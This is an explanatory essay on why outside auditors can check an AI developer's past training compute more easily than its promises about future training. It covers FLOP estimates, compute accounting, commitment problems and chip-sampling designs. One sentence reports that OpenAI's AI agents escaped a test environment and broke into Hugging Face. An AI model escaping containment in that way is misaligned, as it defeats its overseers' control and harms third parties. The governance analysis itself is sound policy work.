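# Why auditing past AI training is easier than binding future AI development

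## Background: training runs, audits and promises

AI developers make claims about past training, such as how much computing power a model used, what data it was trained on and how it performed on safety tests. They also make promises about future training, such as pledges to pause if a model becomes too dangerous or to stay below an agreed size. Regulators, rival companies and foreign governments may need to rely on these claims and promises, but they have little reason to take a developer's word.

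Outside auditors can check a developer's past training much more easily than its promises about future training. They can often establish what a developer has already trained, because training uses large amounts of recorded computing power and leaves a model to test. However, they can miss a run that the developer never declared. When a developer makes a promise about future training, auditors have nothing to inspect yet, and the developer can drop the promise when incentives change, though engineers may be able to build some limits into the hardware.

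A developer might say "we trained no model above 10^26 FLOP last year" and add "we will train none next year". A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of these operations. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research institute Epoch AI, puts recent training runs for frontier models, the most capable of the day, at around 10^26 operations. If everyone on Earth did one calculation per second, that many would take about 400 million years.

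### What a training run consumes

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of weights, a very large set of learned numbers. During training, computers repeatedly run text through the model, measure how badly it predicted that text, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for checking AI training from outside, describes thousands or millions of these updates, carried out on hundreds or thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months.

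A training run is the computation, usually done in stages, that produces a model or trains an existing one further. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which documents a fairly small open model, lists six stages, from pre-training on bulk text to a final round of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training rewards good results. Even a simple limit like "no model above 10^26 FLOP" therefore needs rules for whether the later stages count and whether further training of last year's model is a new run or part of the old one.

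Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip. An H100 draws at most 700 watts. Other hardware, such as network switches, roughly doubles that, and cooling and power conversion add a fifth. The average draw during training is about three quarters of the peak, so the run used about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At around $2 per chip-hour, it cost about $490 million. These estimates are based on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague.

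Epoch AI also estimates that Grok 4, the largest publicly known training run as of July 2026, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The 10^26 threshold is about a fifth of that. At the same efficiency, a developer would cross it after roughly 50 million H100-hours, or three weeks on 100,000 H100s.

Outsiders can roughly estimate such numbers without the developer's help. Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, among other evidence, to estimate that one large OpenAI run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends gives a range of 86 million to 396 million chip-hours. An estimate this rough can show that a very large run took place, but it would be poor evidence that a developer had exceeded a limit by ten per cent.

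Some developers publish their own figures, and *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, collects them in a table. According to the table, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of words), using 2,048 chips for 2.788 million chip-hours, or about eight weeks. The usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token puts the total at around 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of the line in the example. The table also has many blanks. It gives chip-hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss but no chip count or token count, and a chip count for Mistral Large 3 but no hours. Readers can compare two figures only where the developer chose to release both.

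The final training run uses only a small part of a developer's computing. Ostrovsky reports that companies spend many times as much on experiments, dead ends and models they never release, and that final training took less than a quarter of research computing at each of the three companies Epoch AI examined. An auditor who has confirmed the size of the released model still has to account for most of the year's research computing.

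Training runs of a given size also get faster over time. OpenAI took 90 to 100 days to train the original GPT-4. According to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), a single Microsoft site in Atlanta already had the capacity for 23 runs of that size a month. A developer that promised never to repeat the GPT-4 run could break that promise by using the whole site for little more than a day.

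### What it leaves behind

The most obvious remnant of a training run is the model's weights. Anyone who holds them can run the model and test what it can do. Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights partway through training, and their computers log which jobs ran on which chips and for how long.

Teams that release everything show how much material an auditor could have. Instella's developers published checkpoints from every major stage, along with the training code, settings and data mixtures, so that others could reproduce and audit the process. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), a report on a 120-billion-parameter model, distinguishes the public weights and code from "internal evidence", meaning the saved logs, checkpoints and session records that establish how each released checkpoint was produced, in more detail than the code alone can. For the largest commercial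 models, outsiders usually see none of this unless the developer cooperates.

*It's All Training* (2026) gives an example of such bookkeeping. The team added up every project-related job in its cluster's records and got 16,044 chip-hours, of which 6,145 went into producing the final dataset and the rest into exploratory work. The total leaves out 81,264 calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, because they ran on Google's computers and so weren't in the team's job records. The paper discloses the omission, but another developer might not, and its job records would look just as complete.

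### Training is not inference

Running a finished model, for example to answer a chatbot user's question, is called inference. Ostrovsky estimates that a typical answer takes about 100 trillion (10^14) operations. A frontier training run takes about a trillion times as many.

The difference in size is of limited help to an auditor, because the same chips do both jobs and a company with a popular product serves an enormous number of answers. A full data centre might be training a new model or answering customers. One physical clue is that inference needs far less communication between chips, as Shavit notes, which is also why people can run some models on consumer hardware that could never have trained them.

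Proposals for slowing AI development differ in whether they would halt training or limit it. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) contrasts a verification design for each. In the first, inspectors confirm that monitored chips run only inference on permitted models, which would support a complete halt to training. In the second, they confirm that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. Lui considers the second arguably harder technically, but it would let some training continue. Verifying the promise "we will train none above 10^26 next year" requires the second design.

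The boundary is also unclear in practice. In the *It's All Training* project, two thirds of the chip-hours were inference, in which existing models wrote the text used to train the new ones. The project's training took about 16,000 chip-hours if that inference counts, and about 5,000 if it doesn't. A developer near a legal limit would have a strong reason to prefer the narrower definition.

### Verifying, committing and enforcing

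Discussions of AI agreements often run three separate activities together.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines verification as "the ability of a party to attest to the actions of another party". The board thinks outsiders can check some facts about a developer now or soon, including how much computing power it has, how it divides that power between training and inference, and where its training data came from. But it thinks current techniques can't reliably show other parties what goes on inside a model.

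A commitment is a statement about what a party will or will not do. A developer's promise to train no models next year may be sincere, and it may be written into a contract, but no record yet exists that could confirm or refute it.

Enforcement means penalising violations or preventing them, for example through fines, revoked licences or chips that block prohibited training runs. It is separate from detection, and a regulator needs both evidence of a violation and the power to act on it.

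*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of proposed international agreements, similarly divides their components into rules that set out the parties' commitments, institutions that enforce those rules and settle disputes, and technical mechanisms. The technical category includes mechanisms for both verifying and enforcing compliance, which makes sense because some devices could do either. But auditing a declared training run catches a false declaration after the fact, while a hardware control limits in advance what the chip can do.

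An auditor can start checking the claim about last year today, and the finding will stand whatever the developer does next. The auditor can check the claim about next year only gradually, as the months pass. Once that year is over, the claim is as checkable as the one about last year, but by then the forbidden model may exist. Shavit points out that people can copy a model's weights undetectably, so an auditor who discovers the breach in January may have no way to reverse it.

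Shavit's design assumes a developer that would gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. Good audits deter such a developer, but they do less to deter one that decides the model is worth getting caught for. This second case is the simplest form of the commitment problem.

The claim about the past is a negative, so an auditor cannot confirm that a company trained *no* model above 10^26 FLOP just by inspecting the models it shows. Shavit proposes ruling out a forbidden run partly by proving which other runs took place, until all the chips' time is accounted for. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies similar reasoning to network traffic. The auditor keeps a timestamped fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a data centre, and the developer must later match its declared work to those fingerprints.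 Both methods cover only chips the auditor knows about, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no known owner.

Hardware might make a claim about future development stronger than an ordinary promise. Koopmanschap and Barten survey proposals that include chips that run only with a valid licence, limits on the speed of connections between chips, and remote kill-switches. If such a device worked, it would matter much less if the developer later changed its mind. The UN board reports no consensus on whether hardware of this kind is feasible between rival states. Expert estimates range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility, so the idea is for now a research programme.

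### Why the question became pressing in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that the companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and by 2 August Willison, a software developer and blogger, counted 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

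The signatories wanted the means to slow down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause". Some critics thought this too timid. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but "softpedaling".

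The letter argues that competition puts each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together but whoever slows alone loses. Anthropic had already called in June for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. A rival's promise to slow down is worth little to a company that can't verify it. Nolan reports experts saying that the companies want government-backed rules that can verify a slowdown is really happening.

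A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Amodei called for slower capability gains the same month. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that includes outside audits and speed limits. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

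The tools the letter asked for are not ready. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a non-specialist's survey, David (in Somerville) (2026) judges that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes a more modest start, in which companies would regularly report how they divide their computing power between research and serving customers, and outside auditors would check the reports.

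In December the US government secured a vaguer commitment. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

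## Why a record is stronger than a promise

Five premises support the conclusion that a regulator should rely more on an audit of a developer's training last year than on the developer's pledge about next year. First, a past run has left many independent traces, unlike a run that hasn't happened yet. Second, the claim about last year is already true or false. Third, changing incentives can lead the developer to break its pledge but can't alter what it did last year. Fourth, the regulator can detect a breach of the pledge only after it happens. Fifth, detecting a breach doesn't punish the developer. All five are roughly right, but each needs some qualification.

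### A past run leaves traces

*Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (Lewis, 1979) gives a precise version of the idea that the past leaves more evidence than the future. In Lewis's example, Richard Nixon presses a nuclear launch button in the last days of his presidency, but the signal vanishes on its way to the rockets. No war follows, but there is still a fingerprint on the button, a click on a tape recording, a slightly warmer wire, and light flying out of the window with the image of Nixon's finger. One tiny miracle is enough to stop the war, but a perfect cover-up would take many miracles of different kinds, because cooling the wire would not erase the click from the tape.

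Lewis called the general pattern the asymmetry of overdetermination. A determinant of a fact is a minimal set of conditions that guarantees it, given the laws of nature. Before an event, there are usually only one or two determinants. Afterwards there are very many, because many separate combinations of traces would each establish what happened.

In *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method*, the philosopher of science Cleland (2001) uses this asymmetry to defend fields like geology against the charge that they can't test claims about the past. A volcano throws out ash, pumice, basalt and gas, and a geologist can infer the eruption from a small fraction of this material. Predicting the eruption is much harder because it depends on many conditions, some of them unknown. Cleland also considers the perfect crime, where the criminal has to remove every footprint and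 skin particle separately, though a single decision not to fire the gun would have prevented them all. In *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science*, Cleland points out that seismologists can explain earthquakes in remarkable detail but can't predict them.

A large training run leaves several kinds of evidence, so an auditor who can't get its logs may still be able to use its power bills or its weights. Next year's run, by contrast, may depend on a single decision that the developer's board hasn't made yet.

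Lewis's thesis is about physics, but an auditor needs evidence that people can read, and Lewis thought most traces were too small, scattered or complicated for any human detective. Cleland makes a weaker claim that is more useful here, that a small collection of traces can make one explanation highly probable even if it doesn't prove what happened. Philosophers also dispute what Lewis built on the asymmetry. *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (Elga, 2000) argues from irreversible physical processes that Lewis's theory of "what would have happened if" fails in many ordinary cases. That is a problem for the theory, but it gives an auditor little reason to doubt evidence such as footprints or electricity bills. Cleland reports general agreement that the asymmetry is real at the scale of everyday objects, whatever its physical source.

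The traces of an AI training run are less likely to be independent of each other than those of a burglary. A burglar needs different methods to remove a fingerprint and a camera recording, but one administrator may be able to delete a run's logs, checkpoints and weights with a few commands. A developer could also forge its records or never keep any. Auditors should therefore give most weight to traces that other parties hold, such as a utility's meter readings or a chip maker's sales records. Lewis answered the worry about faked traces similarly, by widening the evidence to include signs of whether anyone had the means to fake them.

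A future training run does leave some evidence in advance, because developers order chips and sign power contracts long before they train anything. But these preparations only show what a developer could do, since the developer could instead use the same data centre next year to answer customers' questions.

### A past claim is already true or false

A developer's claim about last year's training is already true or false before an auditor arrives, so the auditor only has to find out which. A promise is about what the developer will do, and the developer can still keep or break it.

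The premise holds as a claim about access, because people can find out now what a developer did last year but not what it will do next year. The sentence "this developer will train no model above 10^26 FLOP next year" may already be true or false, although nobody knows which. Lewis's own discussion assumes determinism, under which present conditions already fix everything that will happen. But even if determinism is true, the conditions that fix next year's decision include rivals' research results, investors' moods and perhaps an election, and no auditor can inspect them all and work out what the developer will do.

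Whether a developer means its promise is a present fact, and budgets, internal memos and interviews are evidence of it. But a sincere promise can still fail. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Standard models of signalling between states treat a state's underlying preferences as fixed, but officials leave office and the ones who stay can change their minds. The paper calls this the "type shift" problem. Companies have the same problem, because a chief executive may promise in good faith to pause and then lose the job to someone who wants to go faster.

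Some claims about the past are unclear too. Even a claim about FLOP depends on which computation counts, and "we trained nothing dangerous" is much vaguer. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which analyses coordination failures in labour markets and AI, observes that people may not agree on which capabilities are dangerous until someone has developed them. The premise therefore works best for claims in agreed units. The parties to a promise not to build anything dangerous have to agree on what the promise means, as well as wait to see whether it is kept.

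### Later incentives can undo a promise

A plan can be the best one available when a government announces it and stop being the best one later, even if nothing unexpected happens. Economists call this time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates it with a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. People would build elsewhere if they believed it. But they know that once the houses are up, the government will prefer protecting them to letting them flood, so they build anyway, and the army engineers put up the dams and levees.

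Kydland and Prescott set out the general case with two periods. People's decisions today depend partly on what they expect the government to do tomorrow, so the best plan takes account of how tomorrow's policy will affect today's behaviour. When tomorrow comes, that behaviour is in the past and policy can no longer change it. A government that chooses the best policy at each moment will therefore depart from the plan that was best overall, even if it considers the whole future at every step. This happens because nothing makes later policymakers give weight to the expectations that people relied on earlier.

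Patents have the same structure. Inventors work because they expect protection, but once the invention exists, society would gain by letting everyone copy it. Similarly, a pledge to pause AI training is valuable to the developer largely because of what others do in response, such as a regulator holding back a stricter rule or a rival agreeing to slow down. Once they have done so, the developer already has much of that value, and resuming may look better than waiting. The incentive to defect is strongest once others have restrained themselves, which *The Tragedy of Productivity* lists among the barriers to AI agreements.

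Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states fight when both would lose less by settling. One reason is private information about their strength or resolve. Another is the commitment problem, in which one state will later gain by breaking the deal. Better information doesn't remove this problem, because it can arise even when the states understand each other perfectly.

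Fearon's model of preventive war shows how the lack of a binding promise can lead to war. Two states are dividing something worth 1 each year, and both value each year at 0.9 of the year before, so the whole stream is worth 10 today. Suppose, for illustration, that the rising state has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war this year and a 70 per cent chance from next year, and that the declining state would lose 1 from the fighting itself, whoever won. If the declining state fights now, it expects 60 per cent of 10, minus 1, which is 5. If it keeps the peace, the rising state can offer it at most everything this year, worth 1. From next year the rising state will be strong enough to take 0.8 a year, leaving the declining state 0.2 a year, which is worth 1.8 today. Peace is therefore worth at most 2.8 to the declining state, so it attacks. Both states would do better with a permanent split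 of 55 to 45 in the declining state's favour, but the rising state can't bind itself to keep to that split once it is stronger.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to a race for superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Powell (2006) warns that "commitment problem" can become a catch-all label for any failure to agree. For promises about AI, the specific problem is usually a shift in advantage, in which a party becomes stronger, or stands to gain more from going ahead, after others have acted on its word.

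People can sometimes bind themselves. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Patell and Guest quote, thought that constraining an adversary may depend on "the power to bind oneself". A developer or a state might "tie its hands" by making a later breach more damaging to itself, for example by staking its reputation in public. Or it might make a large sacrifice now to show that it is serious. Patell and Guest think that sacrificing up front works badly when the prize is a decisive lead over other states. An aggressive state has even more reason than a restrained one to avoid a preventive attack while it builds that lead, so it would make the same sacrifice and break its word later. Tying hands is more promising in principle, but the later penalty has to exceed the value of the lead.

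A party could also remove the option. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee, and their examples include AI systems that reliably refuse to help attack other countries. If such a guarantee worked, later incentives would matter much less. But rivals would have to verify that the known systems have this limit and that no secret systems lack it. Both are facts about the present, so rivals would not have to rely on a promise about the future.

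### A breach comes to light afterwards

Auditors can catch a false record or a broken promise only after the event, but the other party can wait for a record to be checked before acting on it. A regulator, for example, can check a developer's record before deciding whether to grant a licence. A rival that pauses its own training in return for a promise has to act before it can check whether the promise was kept, and it can't recover the lost months if the promise is broken.

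Inspectors can shorten the wait by monitoring runs in progress. To catch a breach in time, they must detect it within the breakout time, which is how long a party needs to get from first breaking a limit to reaching what the limit exists to prevent. If a run takes three weeks to pass 10^26 FLOP, a quarterly report could easily arrive after the model was finished, while a daily check would leave most of the run still to go.

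Breakout time also changes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in which two leading AI powers stop advancing their models but keep adding computing power, which lets a cheater advance faster in secret. In the model, the time a country has to respond to a secret advance falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months two years later, although the gap in capabilities stays the same. A monitoring system that was fast enough when the parties signed could therefore become too slow even if both kept the agreement.

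### Detection is not punishment

*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) describes how Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, put this problem to arms-control negotiators in a 1961 article. American debates at the time were mostly about how to detect violations, especially of a proposed ban on nuclear tests. Iklé replied that even a very high chance of detection won't deter a government that expects to discourage, dodge or absorb the response to a violation.

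*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) had already divided the possible consequences of a detected violation into four kinds: world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures that restore the situation without an agreement, and measures that go further. Iklé had little faith in world opinion, because "memory is so short". He also didn't expect restoring the old situation to deter much, because a violator could reason "heads you lose, tails we're even": it gains if nobody notices and ends up no worse off if somebody does. Only measures that leave the violator worse off would deter it reliably, but the country that imposes them has to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

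If one AI company discovers that another has broken a joint pause, its easiest response is to resume training. That is a restorative measure in Iklé's sense, and it lets the violator keep its head start.

Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, turned this reasoning into a formula. Let x be the chance that the inspector responds when the other side really is cheating, and y the chance that the inspector leaves an honest party alone. Score the inspected party's outcomes from 0, for a false accusation, to 1, for cheating successfully. Let V2 be the value of cheating and facing a response, and V3 the value of complying in peace. The party complies only if

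x(1 − V2) + yV3 > 1.

Suppose compliance is worth 0.7 and the inspector leaves honest parties alone 95 per cent of the time. If a response leaves a cheater with only 0.2, a 42 per cent chance of a response is enough to deter cheating. If it leaves the cheater with 0.6, the chance has to be about 84 per cent. If it leaves the cheater with 0.7, the same as for complying, the required chance would exceed 100 per cent, so even perfect detection fails. This last case is what Iklé called "tails we're even". Lippitz and Strait define x as the chance of a *response* because evidence that leads to no action is of little concern to the cheater.

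A simpler model shows what is special about AI. Suppose a violator gains G from breaking a promise and keeps the gain even if an auditor catches it. The auditor catches violations with probability p and imposes a penalty S when it does. The violator benefits from cheating whenever G is greater than pS. If G is 20 and S is 10, the violator has a net gain of 10 even when detection is certain. Better auditing can't help, because p is already at its maximum. To deter cheating, the penalty would have to exceed 20, or 40 if the auditor caught only half of all violations.

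If the auditor can also take away the gain, the violator keeps G only when it isn't caught, and cheating stops being worthwhile once p exceeds G/(G + S), or two thirds with the same numbers. A court can order a company to return money, but it can't be sure of recovering every copy of a model's weights, and it can't make engineers forget what they learned from training it. For AI, the version of the auditing model in which the violator keeps the gain even when caught will often be the right one.

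An accurate record is useful even if nobody is punished for what it shows. A government that learns a rival has trained a very large model can change its own plans, and a customer can buy elsewhere. A promise that nobody will enforce gives them much less to act on. Enforcement still matters for records, because a developer that faces no penalty for lying about last year's training has less reason to tell the truth.

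### Repeated dealings can hold a promise together

The single-breach model leaves out the parties' future relationship. Companies and states deal with each other for years, so a violator may lose more if cooperation collapses than it gains by cheating.

Suppose that in each period a party gets 3 if both sides show restraint, 5 if it cheats undetected, and 1 after the agreement collapses. It values each period at d times the one before, where d is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A lower d means less patience, or less confidence that the relationship will last. Cheating is detected after k periods, and cooperation then ends for good.

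Permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − d). Cheating brings 5 for k periods and 1 from then on, which is worth [5(1 − d^k) + d^k]/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good when 5 − 4d^k is no more than 3, or

d^k ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

With d at 0.9, the agreement holds for a detection delay of up to six periods, since 0.9^6 is about 0.53 and 0.9^7 is about 0.48. The total value of restraint is 30, while the total value of cheating is 28.7 if detection takes six periods and 30.9 if it takes seven. If cheating yields 9 instead of 5, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the longest tolerable delay falls to two periods. The table gives the longest delay for some other values.

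| Payoff per period from unseen cheating | d = 0.95 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 periods | 6 periods | 3 periods |
| 9 | 5 periods | 2 periods | 1 period |
| 21 | 2 periods | 1 period | none |

Auditing helps in this model because faster detection can make an otherwise worthless promise credible. But the same audit schedule can be enough for one promise and useless for another, depending on how much there is to gain from cheating. *The Tragedy of Productivity* suggests why AI developers might be in the worse part of the table. If they see falling behind as certain and immediate, and a catastrophe from racing as merely possible and further off, they may act on the fear of falling behind, which in the model amounts to a lower d.

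All of this assumes that detection reduces the cheater's payoff to 1. That may not happen if secret training gives a party so large a lead that others can no longer retaliate. It might then go on getting 5, or much more, after everyone knows what it did. If the payoff after detection is 3 or higher, cheating beats restraint for any delay of a period or longer and any value of d. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repetition doesn't help them, because whoever is shot can't retaliate later. In Fearon's formal model, peace can't be self-enforcing if the advantage of striking first, measured as the difference in a side's chance of winning, exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war.

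Fearon doubts that many real cases are this extreme. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of attacking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same military technology for years. A decisive lead from AI is also speculative, and Patell and Guest say it is "not at all clear" that one is possible. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verification stabilises an agreement by stopping a cheater from building a large lead. If verification works almost in real time, the paper argues, a cheater would have to complete its decisive action perhaps within hours. The paper also warns that agreements based only on verification would become unstable and dangerous if key states came to believe that such a quick strike was plausible.

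### Reputation and shared interest

Sceptics can point out that people keep most promises without a court or an inspector. A developer that breaks a public pledge may lose staff, customers and the trust of regulators. Governments have similar reasons to keep their word. Roberts counts more than 30 arms-control measures that the United States joined in the four decades after Iklé's article, and reports a good deal of compliance and some serious cheating.

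Sometimes the parties share an interest in restraint. If each side valued mutual restraint at 3 and unseen cheating at 2, neither would gain by cheating on a partner who kept the agreement, and each would mainly need assurance that the other would hold back too. A company that expects its next model to be dangerous and unprofitable needs little outside pressure to delay it.

This objection is right about many promises, so it would be wrong to conclude that promises about AI are worthless, but it is weakest where the stakes are highest. Patell and Guest think reputation gives the United States some reason to keep a promise of restraint, and they cite a survey experiment which found that the prospect of public disapproval can make such assurances credible. But voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the breach seems to benefit their own country. Foreign governments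 usually punish bad faith in later dealings, which a state with overwhelming power might not need. Patell and Guest conclude that the remaining harm to reputation is a real deterrent but probably not enough on its own.

An outsider who relies on a self-enforcing promise also has to judge whether it will stay self-enforcing. That means estimating how much the developer would gain by cheating next year, how patient it will be, and whether a decisive lead will be within reach. An auditor of last year's training doesn't have to make these forecasts.

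Reputation depends on records. Partners can punish a broken promise only after they learn of it, and the delay k in the repeated model measures how long that takes. If auditors check completed training every month instead of every year, a developer that breaks a promise has less time to profit before its partners respond.

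## Checking how much computing power was used, and for what

An auditor can check a developer's use of computing power much as an accountant checks a company's spending. The auditor lists the developer's chips, collects a log of the jobs that ran on them, sorts those jobs by type, and checks that the hours in the log add up to the hours the chips had available. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this "compute accounting". If it works, it shows that the developer has too few unexplained chip-hours for a forbidden training run.

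Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s, which provide 876 million chip-hours a year. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take roughly 50 million of them at Grok 4's estimated efficiency, so an auditor can rule out such a run only if fewer than that are unaccounted for. The company therefore has to account for about 94 per cent of its chip time. A company with a million H100s would have to account for more than 99 per cent.

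### The inventory, the log and the classification

The inventory matters most, because any chip missing from it is also missing from the total. Counting chips doesn't need new technology. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Shavit proposes an international directory that would record each chip's identity number and owner from the factory onwards, with owners reporting resales and breakages. Such a directory is feasible because few factories can make chips at the necessary level of detail. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen in 2023. The directory would not cover older chips that nobody has located.

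Inspectors would like to ignore small sites, but Scher and Thiergart warn that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several data centres. A single site with 5,000 H100s would need nearly 14 months to do 50 million chip-hours of training. Ten such sites working together could do it in six weeks if they lost no efficiency.

For each job, the log has to record which chips ran it, for how long, who started it, and what code and data it used. The auditor can then test a sample of entries, for example by re-running parts of the declared work.

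Determining what the computing power was used for is harder. Shavit points out that a chip cannot easily detect whether it is training a language model or simulating the climate. The categories an auditor needs also depend on the rule. A limit on the size of training runs requires the auditor to separate training from inference, while a limit on AI research requires separating research from customer service, and both can involve inference.

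### Estimating a run's size in two ways

If a developer declares a training run, an auditor can estimate its size from the model and again from the hardware. The estimate from the model is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

A model's parameters are mostly its weights. When the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The estimate from the hardware is

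training FLOP = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation,

where utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into this arithmetic. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data or for each other.

DeepSeek-V3 is an old model, released in December 2024, but DeepSeek published enough about it to calculate both sides. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so the first formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

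The run used 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 10^10 chip-seconds, on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Each chip can do about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training, so at full speed the chips could have done about 10^25 operations. The two estimates agree if utilisation was about 33 per cent, which is believable because developers of large language models have mostly reported figures between 30 and 50 per cent.

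An auditor could use an implausible result to decide what to investigate. If the auditor mistakenly counted all 671 billion parameters, the estimate would come to 6 × 10^25 FLOP, about six times what the chips could have done at full speed. An implied utilisation of 90 per cent would suggest that the developer had used more chips than it declared. Utilisation of only 10 per cent would suggest that the chips had spent much of their time on other work, or that the developer's engineers had used them inefficiently.

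The check is only as precise as the estimate of utilisation. DeepSeek did much of its training in an 8-bit format, which doubles the chips' peak speed, and its utilisation was about 17 per cent when measured against that higher peak. The factor of six also works less well for reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of its time generating answers.

Both sides of this calculation come from DeepSeek. A developer that wanted to understate the size of a run could invent matching token counts and chip-hours, so an auditor needs at least one figure from another source, such as a power meter. Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 work out at about 1.26 kilowatt-hours of electricity per H100-hour, including cooling. At that rate, DeepSeek's run would have used about 3.5 gigawatt-hours, which an auditor could compare with the electricity company's readings.

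### Inspecting a random sample of chips

This arithmetic can only check runs that the developer has declared. Shavit's 2023 design, which Scher and Thiergart draw on, offers a way to look for undeclared runs on chips that the auditor knows about. Each chip keeps a small record of its activity, and inspectors read the records from a random sample of chips.

A large model doesn't fit into one chip's memory, so each chip in a training run holds a slice of the weights. At random moments the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, pauses the work and copies that slice into the developer's storage. The firmware also computes a hash of the copy, a short string that would be different if even one weight changed and that nobody can use to recover the weights. The chip stores the hash where only the firmware can write, or signs it and sends it to a server that the auditor trusts. The timing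 has to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each copy.

An inspector later visits the data centre, or the developer ships the server to a neutral site. The inspector confirms the chip's serial number, reads the hashes and looks for signs of tampering. For each hash, the developer has to produce a record of the training that led to those weights. The auditor can check the record by re-running parts of the training. Shavit would treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

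A large run uses many chips, and the inspector has to find only one of them. Shavit's Equation 1 gives the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ aTC)(1 − e^(−fTm)))] × (Tm ÷ T)

The right-hand column below applies it to a run of 10^26 FLOP hidden among a million H100-class chips.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | 63 (the result) |
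| p | Desired chance of catching the run | 0.9 |
| H | Size of the run, in FLOP | 10^26 |
| a | Operations one chip can do in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 |
| T | Length of the run | 365 days |
| C | Chips the developer owns | 1,000,000 |
| f | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| Tm | Length of a monitoring period | 30 days |

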